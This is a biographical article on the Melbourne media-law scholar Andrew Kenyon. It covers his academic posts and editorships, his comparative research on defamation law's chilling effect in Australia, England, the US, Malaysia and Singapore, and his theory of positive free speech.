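# Andrew Kenyon, media-law scholar at Melbourne Law School

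## Education, university posts and editorships, 1994 to 2026

Andrew T. Kenyon is a professor at the University of Melbourne's law school who specialises in comparative media law. Media law governs what people and news organisations may publish and what happens when they break the rules. It includes defamation, which lets people sue over publications that harm their reputation, as well as privacy, contempt of court, and the constitutional and human-rights law that protects freedom of expression. These laws differ considerably between countries. A story about a politician that a New York newspaper can print at little legal risk may cost a Sydney newspaper heavily in damages. Comparative scholars study how legal systems reach such different results and how the differences affect reporting and public debate.

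Kenyon's comparative research mainly covers Australia, the UK, the USA, Malaysia and Singapore, according to his Melbourne Law School staff profile, *Professor Andrew Kenyon*. He combines doctrinal research (the close reading of cases and statutes) with empirical work on litigation and newsrooms, and draws on media studies and political philosophy. He worked first on defamation and then on a democratic theory of free speech, which he set out at book length in *Democracy of Expression* (2021). He is now also an investigator in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a multi-university research centre based at RMIT University in Melbourne.

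### Degrees and first posts

Kenyon earned a Bachelor of Laws with first-class honours at the University of Melbourne in 1994 and was admitted to practise in the Supreme Court of Victoria the next year. He then won a Menzies Memorial Scholarship in Law to study at the University of London, where he completed a Master of Laws with distinction in 1997. He received his doctorate from Melbourne in 2002. Michael Jones, who set out this record in 2009 for a University of Melbourne archive, adds that Kenyon worked as a research fellow for several years before the law school employed him as an academic in 2002.

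By then he had edited a law journal and sat on the board of the Arts Law Centre of Australia, which gives artists legal advice, since 1999. He had also joined the national council of Museums Australia in 2001. Kenyon was an associate professor at the time of the Socio-Legal Studies Association's *Centre for Media and Communications Law*, an early description of the research centre he directed. He was a full professor by 2008.

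### The Centre for Media and Communications Law

That centre, usually shortened to CMCL, was the law school's base for research, teaching and public discussion of media and communications law. Its predecessor, the Centre for Media, Communications and IT Law, had a somewhat different focus. Melbourne Law School's *CMCITL Publications* lists eight research papers from 1996 to 1999, three of them on telecommunications regulation. The others cover internet publishing, the classification system run by Australia's chief censor, and free speech law in Australia, Canada and Europe.

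Kenyon probably took over the centre in January 2003, the date Jones gives, although his staff profile gives 2004. Jones was writing while Kenyon still held the post and had records from one of Kenyon's research projects. The archive of the older centre's work in Melbourne Law School's *Publications* also stops before 2003. According to the profile, Kenyon shared the role in the later years and left it in 2018, so he ran the centre for about fifteen years on either date. One person he shared it with was Jason Bosland, a research fellow at the centre in 2008, whom the school calls "Co-Director" in a news item on the home page, Melbourne Law School's *Centre for Media and Communications Law*.

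Melbourne Law School's *2008 Research Report* (2008) gives a full account of the work that year. The staff was small. Kenyon's deputy director was Megan Richardson, a professor who worked on intellectual property and privacy, and they had an administrator and three research fellows. An advisory board of people from the media industries and legal practice assisted them, and outside sponsors and research partners added to the law school's funding.

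The centre's staff and associates used those resources for six major research projects. One dealt with defamation law and journalism in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, and another with the theory of free expression. The other four covered copyright in the digital collections of museums and libraries, the legal protection of digital television, amateur media, and controls on cross-border tobacco advertising under a World Health Organization convention. Telecommunications, which had been prominent in the predecessor's papers, was no longer among the topics. Kenyon was not solely responsible for this change, since several of the projects belonged to colleagues, but speech and journalism became central to the centre's work while he was in charge.

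The centre also ran events, many of them for practising lawyers as much as for academics. Commercial law firms in Melbourne and Sydney hosted several of the 2008 seminars, and speakers often included barristers. Kenyon spoke in Sydney that April with Bruce McClintock, a senior barrister, on alternatives to defamation. In November the centre held a two-day conference, "Media, Communications and Public Speech", with keynote speakers from Australia, Singapore, South Africa and England. In his later work, Kenyon uses "public speech" to mean communication about public matters that reaches and forms publics.

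Directing CMCL therefore involved keeping sponsors, receiving visiting scholars, supervising research students and producing a journal from the centre's offices. The centre's events programme had grown by 2014. In April that year, Kenyon brought law academics from five countries to Melbourne for two days of discussion on defamation and privacy. Melbourne Law School also records a June seminar on election reporting with journalists from Fiji and Tonga, and a July lecture by Thomas Drake, who had exposed waste and mass surveillance at the US National Security Agency. The centre also ran an essay competition for final-year law students and recent graduates in Australia and New Zealand. The winner received $1,500 and an invitation to develop the paper for possible publication in the centre's journal, according to Melbourne Law School's *CMCL Medal*.

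Kenyon now belongs to the Melbourne Media Law Network, which Melbourne Law School has also called the Media and Communications Law Research Network.

### Offices in the university and outside it

Kenyon was President of the Law and Society Association of Australia and New Zealand in 2006 and 2007. Researchers in law and society study how law works in practice, often with social science methods, and the presidency suited Kenyon, who was then researching newsrooms as well as judgments. He was Deputy Dean of the law school from 2010 to 2013, while still directing the centre.

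His most senior university office was President of the Academic Board, in 2021 and 2022. He had previously been its Deputy Vice-President and Vice-President. The Board answers to the Council, the university's governing body, for the quality of teaching and research. According to the University of Melbourne's *Role of the Academic Board*, it approves new courses and subjects and sets policy on admissions, assessment, and the selection of students for prizes and scholarships. It also hears students' final appeals within the university.

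The Board is large because every salaried professor is a member. It elects its President for two years. The President chairs its meetings, sits on the Council and the university's executive committee, and may act alone on urgent or routine business but must report it to the next meeting. The job includes keeping the Board's oversight distinct from day-to-day management, according to the University of Melbourne's *Academic Board Handbook 2026* (2026). The Board's secretary looks after a policy on academic freedom of expression, which is close to Kenyon's subject, and other policies that mostly concern admissions, assessment, student conduct and appeals.

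David Shallcross, a chemical engineer who was Deputy Vice-President during Kenyon's term, holds that presidency for 2025 and 2026. Kenyon's current office is in the law school, where his profile listed him as Associate Dean (Academic Staffing) in November 2025. In June 2026 his entry in the University of Melbourne's directory of experts listed him only as professor, with 106 scholarly works and 12 projects. The directory does not usually list faculty offices, so the omission is weak evidence that he has given up the associate deanship.

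He has also held visiting professorships at the University of British Columbia, the London School of Economics, Queen Mary University of London, and Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. ADM+S's *Andrew Kenyon* lists the same four and gives his position in that centre as Associate Investigator at its Melbourne node. Unlike Australia, Canada and England, whose law is largely based on English common law, France has a civil-law system built on codes and a different tradition of thinking about what the state owes to free expression.

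### Journals and edited books

In 1999 Kenyon became editor of Melbourne Law School's *Media & Arts Law Review*, then three years old. He edited it until 2012, sharing the work with colleagues from 2009. It is a quarterly, and two anonymous specialists assess each article without knowing who wrote it. Its subjects include defamation, privacy, contempt, free speech, copyright and cultural heritage. The 2008 volume had articles on the defamation jury, civil defamation law in China, Google's project to digitise libraries, and the new exception for parody and satire in Australian copyright law. Contributing editors abroad also send in reports of new cases and legislation, which are useful for comparing legal systems.

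Kenyon remains on the editorial board. Bosland and Brendan Clift of the University of New South Wales are now the two general editors. The journal still covers a wide range of topics; in 2024, for example, it published a double issue on Taylor Swift and the law.

Kenyon now edits the Journal of Media Law with Jacob Rowbottom of Oxford and Nicole Moreham of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. It first appeared in 2009 and comes out twice a year. This journal also publishes on defamation, privacy and copyright, but it leaves out art and museums and gives more room to media regulation and ownership, data protection and social media. Its publisher aims it at judges, practising lawyers and regulators as well as academics. Its articles often discuss how to weigh the freedom of expression of the media or individuals against competing interests.

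Kenyon remained involved in the arts after leaving the boards of arts and museum bodies in 2005 and 2006. In June 2008 he helped run a workshop on copyright and cultural collections that brought together artists, collecting institutions and copyright lawyers. The head of the Arts Law Centre was among the discussants. He has also co-edited books on intellectual property law.

Kenyon, Richardson and Sam Ricketson edited *Landmarks in Australian Intellectual Property Law* (2009), a collection on leading cases. Richardson's chapter is on *Pacific Dunlop v Hogan*, in which the actor Paul Hogan sued over a shoe advertisement that borrowed from his film *Crocodile Dundee*. *The Law of Reputation and Brands in the Asia Pacific*, which the bookseller LoveReading lists among Kenyon's titles, is closer to his main field. Trade mark law protects a company's brand against rivals much as defamation law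 protects a person's name against publishers, though the two areas developed separately and use different tests. Kenyon also contributed to the introduction of *Across Intellectual Property* (2020) and to a chapter on empirical research in intellectual property law, which extends the interest in evidence found throughout his defamation work to another field.

### Research grants

Much of Kenyon's research has depended on grants from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the national body that funds university research. Academics submit proposals, and the ARC gives the investigators named in successful ones a fixed sum over a fixed number of years. Discovery grants fund research on questions the researchers choose themselves, Linkage grants fund work with an outside partner such as a museum or government agency, and a third scheme funds equipment and databases that several universities can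 use.

Kenyon has held several Discovery and Linkage grants. Such grants are modest by the standards of laboratory science. Six Discovery projects began at Melbourne Law School in 2008, most of them lasting three years, with grants ranging from $157,618 to $543,000. Kenyon was also one of seven investigators, each from a different institution, who shared $169,776 under the infrastructure scheme to put Australian legal scholarship online. The scheme also led to the 2009 archive entry on him, because he had joined a project to build a national archive of social science data, and its Melbourne team was using the records of his first Discovery project as material. Kenyon and Tim Marjoribanks had run that Discovery project from 2003 to 2006, comparing how defamation law affected news production in Australia and the United States.

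## Research on defamation law and the news, 2001 to 2016

In his early research, Kenyon studied whether defamation law stops the media from publishing things the public should know. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that speakers hold back lawful, valuable speech because they fear liability or the cost of a trial. The phrase appeals to newspapers, which want to face fewer suits. The effect is hard to test because the best evidence would be the articles that editors never ran.

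Much of the legal writing on defamation compared judgments from different countries. In *Defamation and Critique*, a review of three books on political speech, Kenyon (2001) urged researchers to also study how lawyers run cases and how journalists produce news. He was then working on his doctoral thesis, *Word Games*, about the meaning of publications in defamation law and practice in England, New South Wales and Victoria.

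Kenyon's *Lange and Reynolds Qualified Privilege* (2004) drew on the leading British study of defamation law's chilling effect, *Libel and the Media* (1997) by Eric Barendt and colleagues. They had found that the law chills speech directly when lawyers advise an editor to cut a passage, and structurally when journalists have absorbed the law's limits so well that they never write the passage.

### One story under four rules

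Suppose a newspaper reports that a planning minister took a bribe from a property developer. The reporter has two sources in the minister's office, but neither will testify, so the newspaper cannot prove the story even though it may well be true.

Under the traditional common law, which Australia inherited from England, the minister must show that the newspaper published the article, that readers would identify him in it and that it would lower his reputation. The court then presumes that the allegation is false and caused damage, as Rolph explains in *Serious Harm to Reputation* (2026). The minister does not have to show that the reporter was careless.

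The newspaper must now find a defence. Truth and fair comment both require it to prove its facts. Qualified privilege doesn't require that proof, and only malice defeats it. But the privilege traditionally covered statements between people who shared a duty or an interest. It would have protected a complaint about the bribe to the proper authorities, but not an article for the general public, so the minister wins.

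In the United States, a public official who sued over a report based on two well-placed sources would almost certainly lose. Under *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the official must prove "actual malice". Weaver, Kenyon and colleagues (2004), in *Defamation Law and Free Speech*, explain that this means showing that the publisher knew the statement was untrue or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Spite is irrelevant to this test. A reporter who trusted the two sources did neither, even if a more careful reporter would have made further calls. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures.

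The Australian rule comes from *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), a suit by David Lange, a prime minister of New Zealand, over a current affairs programme. The High Court held that qualified privilege could cover political communication to the general public, but only if the publisher proved that it acted reasonably. According to Kenyon, the newspaper would usually have to show that it had reasonable grounds to believe the story, did not believe it false, made proper inquiries and, where practical, sought and printed the minister's response. An allegation of ministerial bribery is clearly political, so the case would depend on whether the court thought the reporter's checks were good enough.

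The House of Lords took a different course in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), protecting responsible reporting on any matter of public interest rather than creating a special privilege for political reporting. *The Sunday Times* had criticised Albert Reynolds just after he resigned as Ireland's prime minister. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for courts to consider, including the source, the urgency, the tone and whether the article gave the claimant's side. A newspaper sued over a report that a minister took a bribe would have a fair chance of success if it had called him, printed his denial and presented the bribe as a suspicion. It would probably lose if it had announced his guilt on the front page without calling him.

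On these facts *Lange* and *Reynolds* look much alike. They would differ if the developer had bribed a buyer at a supermarket chain instead of a minister. *Lange* privilege would not apply, since it rarely covers business, while English courts had accepted that *Reynolds* could extend to bribery in professional soccer and the use of child labour. Kenyon had already criticised such a narrow idea of politics in 2001, using examples that included the suit McDonald's brought against two British activists. He thought their subject would probably have come within *Reynolds*, but their research would almost certainly have failed Lord Nicholls's factors.

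### Newspapers in Australia and the United States

If *Sullivan* protects newspapers better, American papers should print more damaging allegations than Australian ones. Dent and Kenyon (2004), in *Defamation law's chilling effect*, tested this on more than 1,400 articles from mainstream newspapers in the two countries. They judged whether each article contained an allegation about political or corporate activity that appeared to be defamatory, regardless of who would win a lawsuit over it. Almost any criticism of an identifiable person can count as defamatory, however well founded, so the share of articles with such allegations shows roughly how much critical material a newspaper carries.

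The American articles contained such allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. American papers published more of them about both politicians and companies, but the balance between the two groups differed greatly by country, and Australian papers seemed especially reluctant to accuse companies and business figures. That fits the law, since *Lange* offered little help to business reporters. Some of the American commentary was also far more extreme than anything in the Australian sample.

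Dent and Kenyon concluded only that Australian law "may well have a chilling effect on media content". Bell quotes that wording in *Defamation and reputation in the Australian press* and adds a cultural interpretation, suggesting that Australians may have come to think of reputation more as a matter of private morality than of professional or corporate conduct. If so, an Australian editor might pass over a story about a company for reasons that have little to do with the law.

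The comparison was part of Kenyon's newsroom project with Marjoribanks, and the project's archived records include the article by Dent and Kenyon. The project also dealt with journalists' working practices. *Negotiating news* (Marjoribanks and Kenyon, 2003) is about journalistic practice and defamation law in the two countries. Kenyon and Marjoribanks presented a paper on the same question, *Seeking Sullivan, looking for Lange* (2003), at a communications conference.

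This work also had a use in court. In *Rogers v Nationwide News*, two High Court judges remarked that courts could better judge whether a publisher had acted reasonably if they had evidence of how daily newspapers are produced. Kenyon thought such evidence might lead judges to relax a standard they had applied strictly.

### Lawyers and editors on the new defences

For the same article, Kenyon drew on interviews with 50 defamation practitioners, 23 in London and 27 in Melbourne and Sydney. They included judges, barristers, solicitors and in-house lawyers for media companies, and most spoke for about an hour. He chose interviews over watching trials because most litigation happens out of sight, over many months. He used extensive footnotes to show how many interviewees had made each point, to guard against quoting selectively.

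The London lawyers overwhelmingly thought *Reynolds* was important. Before it, an editor with a good source but no proof gained little by being fair, since a balanced article was as hard to defend as a one-sided one. "So you'd simply go for it," one lawyer recalled. *Reynolds* gave newspapers a legal reason to call the subject of a story and moderate their tone, and the lawyers believed the media were publishing more allegations and whistle-blowers' stories as a result.

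Lawyers also had complaints about the defence. One barrister called it a "sniff test", because so much depended on how the judge felt about the article. Another lawyer warned that it turned the case into a trial of the newspaper's journalists. The worst problem was that the jury had to settle each disputed fact before the judge ruled on the defence. A trial might end with twenty questions for the jury on details such as whether the reporter had phoned once or twice. Kenyon argued that juries in both countries should instead answer the general question of whether the publisher had behaved responsibly or reasonably.

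Interviewees in Australia were harshly critical of *Lange*, which one called "completely hopeless". Most saw no practical difference between its reasonableness test and the one in New South Wales legislation, which had succeeded only a few times since 1974. Yet the lawyers also reported that politicians were suing less and that settlements cost less. One remarked that almost every barrister and judge thought *Lange* had changed nothing, while almost every journalist thought it had. This makes it difficult to measure a chilling effect from judgments alone, because a defence that seldom wins at trial can still discourage a plaintiff who believes it could succeed.

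Weaver and colleagues put similar questions to the English media in 2003 and 2004. Some of the researchers had also interviewed English media in the early 1990s, so the team could compare practice before and after *Reynolds*. They found that *Reynolds* had a moderate effect, greater than *Lange* had in Australia but much smaller than *Sullivan* had in the United States. Some outlets had treated the decision as giving them substantial protection, while others remained very cautious because they were unsure what it meant.

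Kenyon wanted Australian courts to extend *Lange* beyond electoral politics and apply its test more flexibly, with *Reynolds* as a guide. He thought that if this failed, they might have to return to a privilege that only malice could defeat, like the one the High Court had recognised for political material in 1994 and abandoned in *Lange*. In Inforrm's *Gazette of Law and Journalism interview Matt Collins QC* (2016), Collins, an Australian defamation barrister, said that the *Lange* defence had in practice never succeeded.

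Gligorijevic explains in *Taming the 'Chilling Effect' of Defamation Law* (2022) that a 2013 Act in England replaced *Reynolds* with a statutory defence for publishers who reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. The Act also requires claimants to prove serious harm. Australia's 2020 model provisions followed both changes, and Rolph reports that plaintiffs must now prove serious harm everywhere in the country except Western Australia.

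### Malaysia, Singapore and Australia

In *Investigating Chilling Effects* (2010), Kenyon applied the method he had developed with Dent to Malaysia and Singapore, which have a common English legal inheritance and much tighter control of the press. He used the rate of defamatory content as a measure of how free public speech was. The sample covered two weeks in March 2007 and included two newspapers each from Malaysia, Singapore and Australia, and Malaysiakini, an independent Malaysian news site. The newspaper sample consisted of the first five pages of news, opinion pieces, editorials and letters.

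One researcher, an Australian law graduate of Malaysian background who read English and Malay, coded all 2,617 items while working closely with Kenyon. Using one coder made the comparisons more consistent, but any bias in that person's judgment would affect the whole sample.

| | Items coded | Items with a defamatory allegation | Opinion pieces with one | Domestic targets who were politicians or parties |
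|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian newspapers | 1,013 | 28.7% | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Malaysian newspapers | 666 | 17.1% | 7.9% | 24.8% |
| Malaysiakini | 268 | 26.8% | 32.0% | 41.4% |
| Singaporean newspapers | 670 | 18.8% | 19.6% | 4.1% |

The Singaporean and Australian papers chose very different targets, although the overall rates suggest only moderate restraint in Singapore. Of the 187 targets in the two Singaporean newspapers, 113 were foreign and just three were domestic politicians or parties, compared with 183 domestic political targets in the Australian papers. Public bodies and officials made up about a quarter of Singapore's domestic targets, and private individuals made up nearly half. The three political items contained only general criticism and did not allege corruption or misuse of public funds.

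Kenyon also compared criticism of governments with criticism of oppositions. Governments receive far more coverage, so an independent newspaper should print more allegations against them. In Australia, 35% of domestic targets were on the government side and 13% were in the opposition. Malaysiakini's figures were similar, at 31% and 10%. In the Malaysian newspapers, whose owners had close ties to the ruling parties, each side accounted for 12%, which suggests that journalists there treated the opposition much more harshly in proportion to its coverage.

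### How much of the difference comes from law

Kenyon thought these gaps came mainly from differences in the strength of political opposition and civil society, rather than from defamation law. Malaysia and Singapore had very similar defamation rules on paper, and both had strict press licensing, politically connected owners and broadly similar journalistic traditions, yet Malaysian media criticised politicians far more. After the 2008 election the Malaysian opposition held nearly 37% of the lower house, while Singapore's held two of 84 elected seats. Kenyon warned lawyers that in such countries law "may well not be the most significant element".

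Kenyon found that in Singapore, the English-language *Straits Times* carried allegations in 24.4% of items and the Malay-language *Berita Harian* in 12.5%. This gap was wider than the overall gap between Australia and Singapore. The two papers had the same owner and worked under the same law, so something other than defamation law must explain the difference, perhaps readership or the mix of stories.

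However, a weak opposition cannot serve as a wholly separate explanation, because it was partly a result of how politicians used defamation law. Kenyon notes that defamation suits had bankrupted 11 Singaporean opposition politicians in the 20 years to 1993, which disqualified them from parliament. He had also set aside differences in damages and in the defences available to the media. The rules were similar on paper, but the risk of being bankrupted by a suit may have differed. Kenyon partly allowed for this when he described law, ownership, journalism and politics as interacting, and he called for closer study of how Singaporean and Malaysian courts applied the rules.

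The same difficulty affects the comparison with the United States. The two countries differ in much besides defamation law, so it is unclear how much of the threefold gap in content the law produced. A count of allegations also doesn't show how many were true, so some of the additional American material may be speech whose absence elsewhere is no loss. Interviews give more direct evidence of the law's effect, because lawyers can describe how their advice changed, but media lawyers have a stake in the findings. The before-and-after interviews in England avoid the differences between countries, though Weaver and colleagues acknowledged that other legal and procedural changes occurred at about the same time as *Reynolds*.

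Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Stanig (2015), in *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, compared local newspapers across Mexican states, whose speech laws vary. He used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a law's effect from those of other local conditions, and found that harsher laws reduced coverage of official misconduct. By contrast, Gligorijevic cites Ursula Cheer's 2008 study of the New Zealand media, which cast significant doubt on the supposed chilling effect there. Kenyon's work, which falls between the two, gives good reason to think that defamation law affects what newspapers print, but no reliable estimate of how much.

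### The books

*Defamation: Comparative Law and Practice* (Kenyon, 2006) brought the legal analysis and the research on litigation together in one book on England, Australia and the United States. Half of its argument concerns privilege and the rules that followed *Sullivan*, and the other half concerns meaning, the subject of his thesis. In the bribery case, for example, the parties would argue over whether the article accused the minister of taking money or only reported grounds for suspicion, and the answer would determine what the newspaper had to prove. Kenyon's main claim is that how each country manages litigation strongly influences the balance between reputation and free speech, so scholars who compare only the rules will misjudge that balance.

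He and Megan Richardson also edited *New Dimensions in Privacy Law* (2006), a collection of international and comparative essays. The research in Southeast Asia led to *Democracy, Media and Law in Malaysia and Singapore* (2014), which he edited with Marjoribanks and Amanda Whiting. The Portobello Bookshop's *Andrew T Kenyon* describes Whiting as associate director of the Asian Law Centre at Melbourne.

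Kenyon edited *Comparative Defamation and Privacy Law* (2016) for Cambridge University Press. Kenyon's bibliography includes research on how the media inform democracy. By 2016, that question had led him from legal restrictions on speech to the support that states might give it.

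## The case for positive free speech, 2009 to 2022

Kenyon came to positive free speech through research on limits on speech, including defamation law. In the preface to *Democracy of Expression* (Kenyon, 2021), he traces the book to a 2009 ARC grant (DP0985337) for research on public speech, defamation and privacy law. That research dealt with what he calls the negative dimensions of free speech, but it raised wider questions about communicative freedom, and he began the book to pursue them.

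His earlier results on Malaysia and Singapore suggest why. He had concluded that politics shaped newspapers there more than defamation law did. If so, a country could relax its defamation law and still have a narrow public debate.

Kenyon published the theory in stages. His 2014 article "Assuming Free Speech" disputed the idea that speech is free whenever the state is not directly limiting it. *Free-media-speech* (Kenyon, 2014) went further, arguing that the usual reasons for protecting free speech require public media. "Assuming Free Speech" prompted a two-day workshop in 2015 at the London School of Economics, where Kenyon was visiting. He and Andrew Scott, who worked there, edited the resulting collection, *Positive Free Speech* (2020). *Democracy of Expression* followed in 2021, and ADM+S supported the last part of the research.

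Cambridge University Press promotes *Democracy of Expression* with praise from Eric Barendt, Victor Pickard, Adrienne Stone and two others. Barendt writes that it "argues persuasively" for positive rights to free speech and for the role of courts in upholding them. These are publisher's endorsements, not independent reviews, and two of the endorsers have professional ties to Kenyon. Stone is his colleague at Melbourne, and Thomas Gibbons wrote a chapter for *Positive Free Speech*. The endorsements show that senior scholars take the idea seriously, but not how well it stands up to criticism.

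### Negative and positive free speech

Negative free speech is freedom from state restriction, which a court protects when it strikes down a law against criticising the government. Positive free speech also requires the state to enable and support speech, as when a parliament funds a public broadcaster and keeps ministers out of the newsroom.

On Kenyon's view, speech is not free in a country where one company owns all the newspapers and television stations and parliament has closed the public broadcaster, even if the country has abolished censorship and has very mild defamation laws. Speech there would be free on a purely negative view, but on Kenyon's the state is failing in its duty until it acts, perhaps by limiting media ownership or paying for a new broadcaster.

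In *Complicating Freedom*, his introduction to the 2020 collection, Kenyon treats negative and positive as dimensions of one freedom and calls the labels a convenience. Support for speech doesn't make up for censorship, so a state that subsidised newspapers but jailed their editors would still violate free speech. He also points out that free speech could have a positive side without courts recognising a positive legal right. Someone could accept that free speech includes support for speech and still want parliaments, not judges, to provide it.

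Much of Kenyon's own writing concerns the link between positive free speech and democracy. His chapter *Positive Free Speech: A Democratic Freedom* (2021), in the *Oxford Handbook of Freedom of Speech*, concentrates on the legal conditions underlying public speech and their links to democratic constitutions. He chose democracy as the rationale but accepted that positive free speech has other aspects.

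### From democracy to duties on the state

Kenyon set out a compact version of the argument in a chapter for *New Directions for Law in Australia* (2017), edited by Levy, O'Brien and colleagues. He starts from the claim democracies make, however badly they perform, that the people in some sense rule themselves. People can do that only if they can form opinions, individually and together, about what their government does and whether to change it. A wholly elite government makes no such claim, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

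People can't form much of an opinion about things they never hear about, or hear about from only one side. They need what Kenyon calls sustained plural public speech, meaning lasting diversity in the media and other structures behind public debate. This diversity has to last because citizens and watchdog groups hold governments to account between elections as well as during them.

The absence of censorship does not secure this. Kenyon relies on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in 1990 that a laissez-faire policy merely hands the regulation of communication to "nonstate powers". In the imagined country, the company's owner decides what the public hears. Competition might produce more variety than a monopoly, but Kenyon thinks both theory and experience show that diversity needs support beyond markets.

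Kenyon draws on another philosopher, Judith Lichtenberg, to argue that diversity of expression is a matter of free speech and not only of good media policy. Lichtenberg sorts the usual justifications for free speech into two principles. One is that nobody should stop people from speaking, reading or listening as they see fit, and the other is that expression should flourish in many voices. If we forbid censorship because people need to meet and test different ideas, we have the same reason to support diversity. Kenyon concludes that free speech itself places duties on the state.

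This last step is open to doubt, because a right doesn't usually include everything that would make it worth having. The right to vote, for example, doesn't entitle anyone to good candidates. A defender of negative free speech could say that it protects one condition of self-government and leaves the others to elected politicians.

Kenyon replies that the state is always involved. It licenses broadcasters, enforces property rights in newspapers and decides which mergers to allow, so it cannot keep out. If law shapes public speech anyway, judges and legislators need some standard for assessing its effects, and the purposes of free speech are an obvious candidate. This argument gives good reason to treat the structure of the media as a free speech question, but not yet to think that anyone could enforce the duties, or that they are definite enough to enforce.

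### The three conditions

Kenyon's 2025 chapter, *Democratic Freedom of Expression and Disinformation*, lists what sustained, plural public speech requires of the media. The media must be structurally diverse in organisations, people, funding and content, free from domination by political and economic interests, and transparent about ownership, control and content.

Counting newspapers therefore isn't enough. Suppose the monopolist sells its papers to five property developers, who all depend on the same advertisers. There are now five owners but little diversity of funding, and coverage of planning disputes may be no better. A public broadcaster would add a different source of money and a different mission, but it would still fail the independence test if ministers could sack its editors. Kenyon applies the conditions to entertainment and culture as well as to news.

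A state can meet these conditions in various ways. Under negative free speech, the state must not restrict expression unless the restriction passes certain legal tests. Under positive free speech, a court would have to decide whether the state had done enough to make the freedom effective, while leaving the state a real but limited choice of how to do so.

### German broadcasting and French newspapers

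Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has made decisions of this kind about broadcasting since 1961. Article 5 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects the expression of opinion, guarantees the freedom of the press and of broadcast reporting, and forbids censorship. The court has used this brief text to derive detailed rules for how the country must organise television.

The court starts from the view that Article 5 exists to secure the free formation of individual and public opinion. It reasons that a duty not to interfere cannot achieve this, and it therefore held that there must be a "positive order" in which broadcasting expresses the variety of existing opinion as widely and completely as possible. The court treats broadcasting freedom as a condition of the whole system, which must offer diverse content and be free of control by the state or the market.

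Several rules follow from this. In 1986 the court held that the guarantee covers drama, music and entertainment, because people form opinions from these as well as from the news. In 1987 it refused to let public broadcasting be reduced to a minimum service. In 1991 it confirmed that public broadcasters must offer the entire population a comprehensive service with a substantial diversity of opinion. A German parliament can license as many commercial channels as it likes, but commercial television is constitutional only while public broadcasting can carry out that task. This might change if commercial channels ever met the requirements by themselves.

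Kenyon calls the court's approach "precautionary". Courts normally wait until someone has violated a right, but this one wants safeguards in place before anyone gains too much power over public opinion, because that power is hard to reverse. By the time one owner dominates the news, the politicians who could break up the company may need its support to win elections. The court also bars the legislature from confining public broadcasters to their current technology, since they would lose their audiences as people moved elsewhere. In 2014, long after the internet was established, the court still required precautions to protect journalistic diversity.

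Kenyon accepts that German history shaped these decisions and that German lawyers still argue about them, but he sees nothing in the reasoning that limits it to Germany. He points out that the German court's classic decision on freedom of opinion, *Lüth*, quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who called free speech the "matrix" of nearly every other freedom. The quotation is good evidence that judges in both countries regard speech as fundamental, but it gives little support for positive duties, because American courts have shared Cardozo's premise without concluding that such duties exist.

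France is Kenyon's other main example, and *Democracy of Expression* has a chapter on each country. In a 1984 decision on a newspaper ownership law, the French constitutional council rejected the idea that this freedom could be "made the object of a market". The German court held similarly in 1987 that market opportunities might be a matter of economic freedom but not of freedom of opinion. Kenyon also draws on the European Court of Human Rights, which regards states as the ultimate guarantors of pluralism. His full account combines elements supplied by the courts, and he admits that it goes further than the law anywhere in Europe.

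### Different theories of democracy

In *Positive Free Speech and Democracy*, a chapter of the book, Kenyon (2021) argues that his theory does not depend on a particular view of democracy. He presents positive free speech as part of any constitutional democracy's claim to legitimacy, whether one understands democracy in libertarian, republican, agonistic or deliberative terms. This matters because people disagree about what democracy is, and a theory of free speech that depends on one view will persuade only those who already hold it.

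These theories have different ideals. Deliberative democrats want decisions to come out of reasoned public discussion. Agonistic democrats expect lasting conflict and want opponents to compete as legitimate rivals. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, want nobody to live under another's arbitrary power, and libertarians want a small state that leaves people alone. Yet discussion, rivalry and resistance to arbitrary power all require that people can hear more than one side. Libertarian voters also need to know what the government is doing in order to keep it small.

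The argument supports the need for plural speech better than it supports state action to provide it. A libertarian can agree that democracy requires plural speech and still think that a state-funded broadcaster is a greater danger to it than a private monopoly. Republican theorists are much easier to convince, because they already treat private domination as a loss of freedom. Kenyon notes that a republican theory of free speech can lead to results similar to his.

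He also argues that a country needs an independent judiciary and fairly strong protection against censorship before it can usefully pursue positive free speech. Without these, a government could present its control of the media as support.

### Isaiah Berlin's warning

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised a similar danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which distinguished between freedom from interference and the freedom to be one's own master. Berlin thought the idea of self-mastery was open to abuse. If being free means obeying one's true or rational self, a ruler can claim to know people's true selves better than they do, and coerce them in the name of their own freedom.

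Kenyon replies that he uses "positive" differently, to mean enablement, the conditions that let people exercise a freedom. His usage implies nothing about a higher self or the right way to live. A public broadcaster, for example, gives viewers more to choose from without telling them which opinions a rational person would hold. Kenyon adds that Berlin was asking how to limit democracy to protect the individual, not what democracy itself needs, including what communication it needs.

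This answers the philosophical objection, but a practical one remains. A government that pays for journalism can influence it, whatever theory of freedom it holds. In *Complicating Freedom*, Kenyon accepts that governments can support speech in ways that serve their own political ends, and this is one reason he thinks courts must review what they do.

### Whether courts can enforce positive duties

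Many lawyers doubt that judges are suited to this work. One reason, according to the publisher's description of *Positive Free Speech*, is that such duties may be "inherently polycentric" and so political. A polycentric problem has many connected parts, so changing one affects the others. If a court ordered a larger budget for the public broadcaster, the money would have to come from somewhere, and commercial newspapers might lose readers to the broadcaster's free website. A judge who hears from only two parties will miss many of these effects.

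Kenyon acknowledges a general view among the collection's contributors that legislatures are better placed to choose among possible measures and to weigh their costs and interactions. But legislators have a stake in the result, because the structure of the media affects who wins elections. Kenyon therefore concludes in his 2017 chapter that some of that structure has to be settled before ordinary politics begins. Public debate is also supposed to hold legislators to account, so it would be odd to leave its rules entirely to them.

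The German court's method is a middle course between these concerns. The court sets requirements that broadcasting law must meet but leaves many of the choices to the legislature. In *Positive Free Speech from Media Studies and Law*, another chapter of the book, Kenyon (2021) sees value in courts framing such obligations where other institutions fail to act, and suggests that the need may not be rare.

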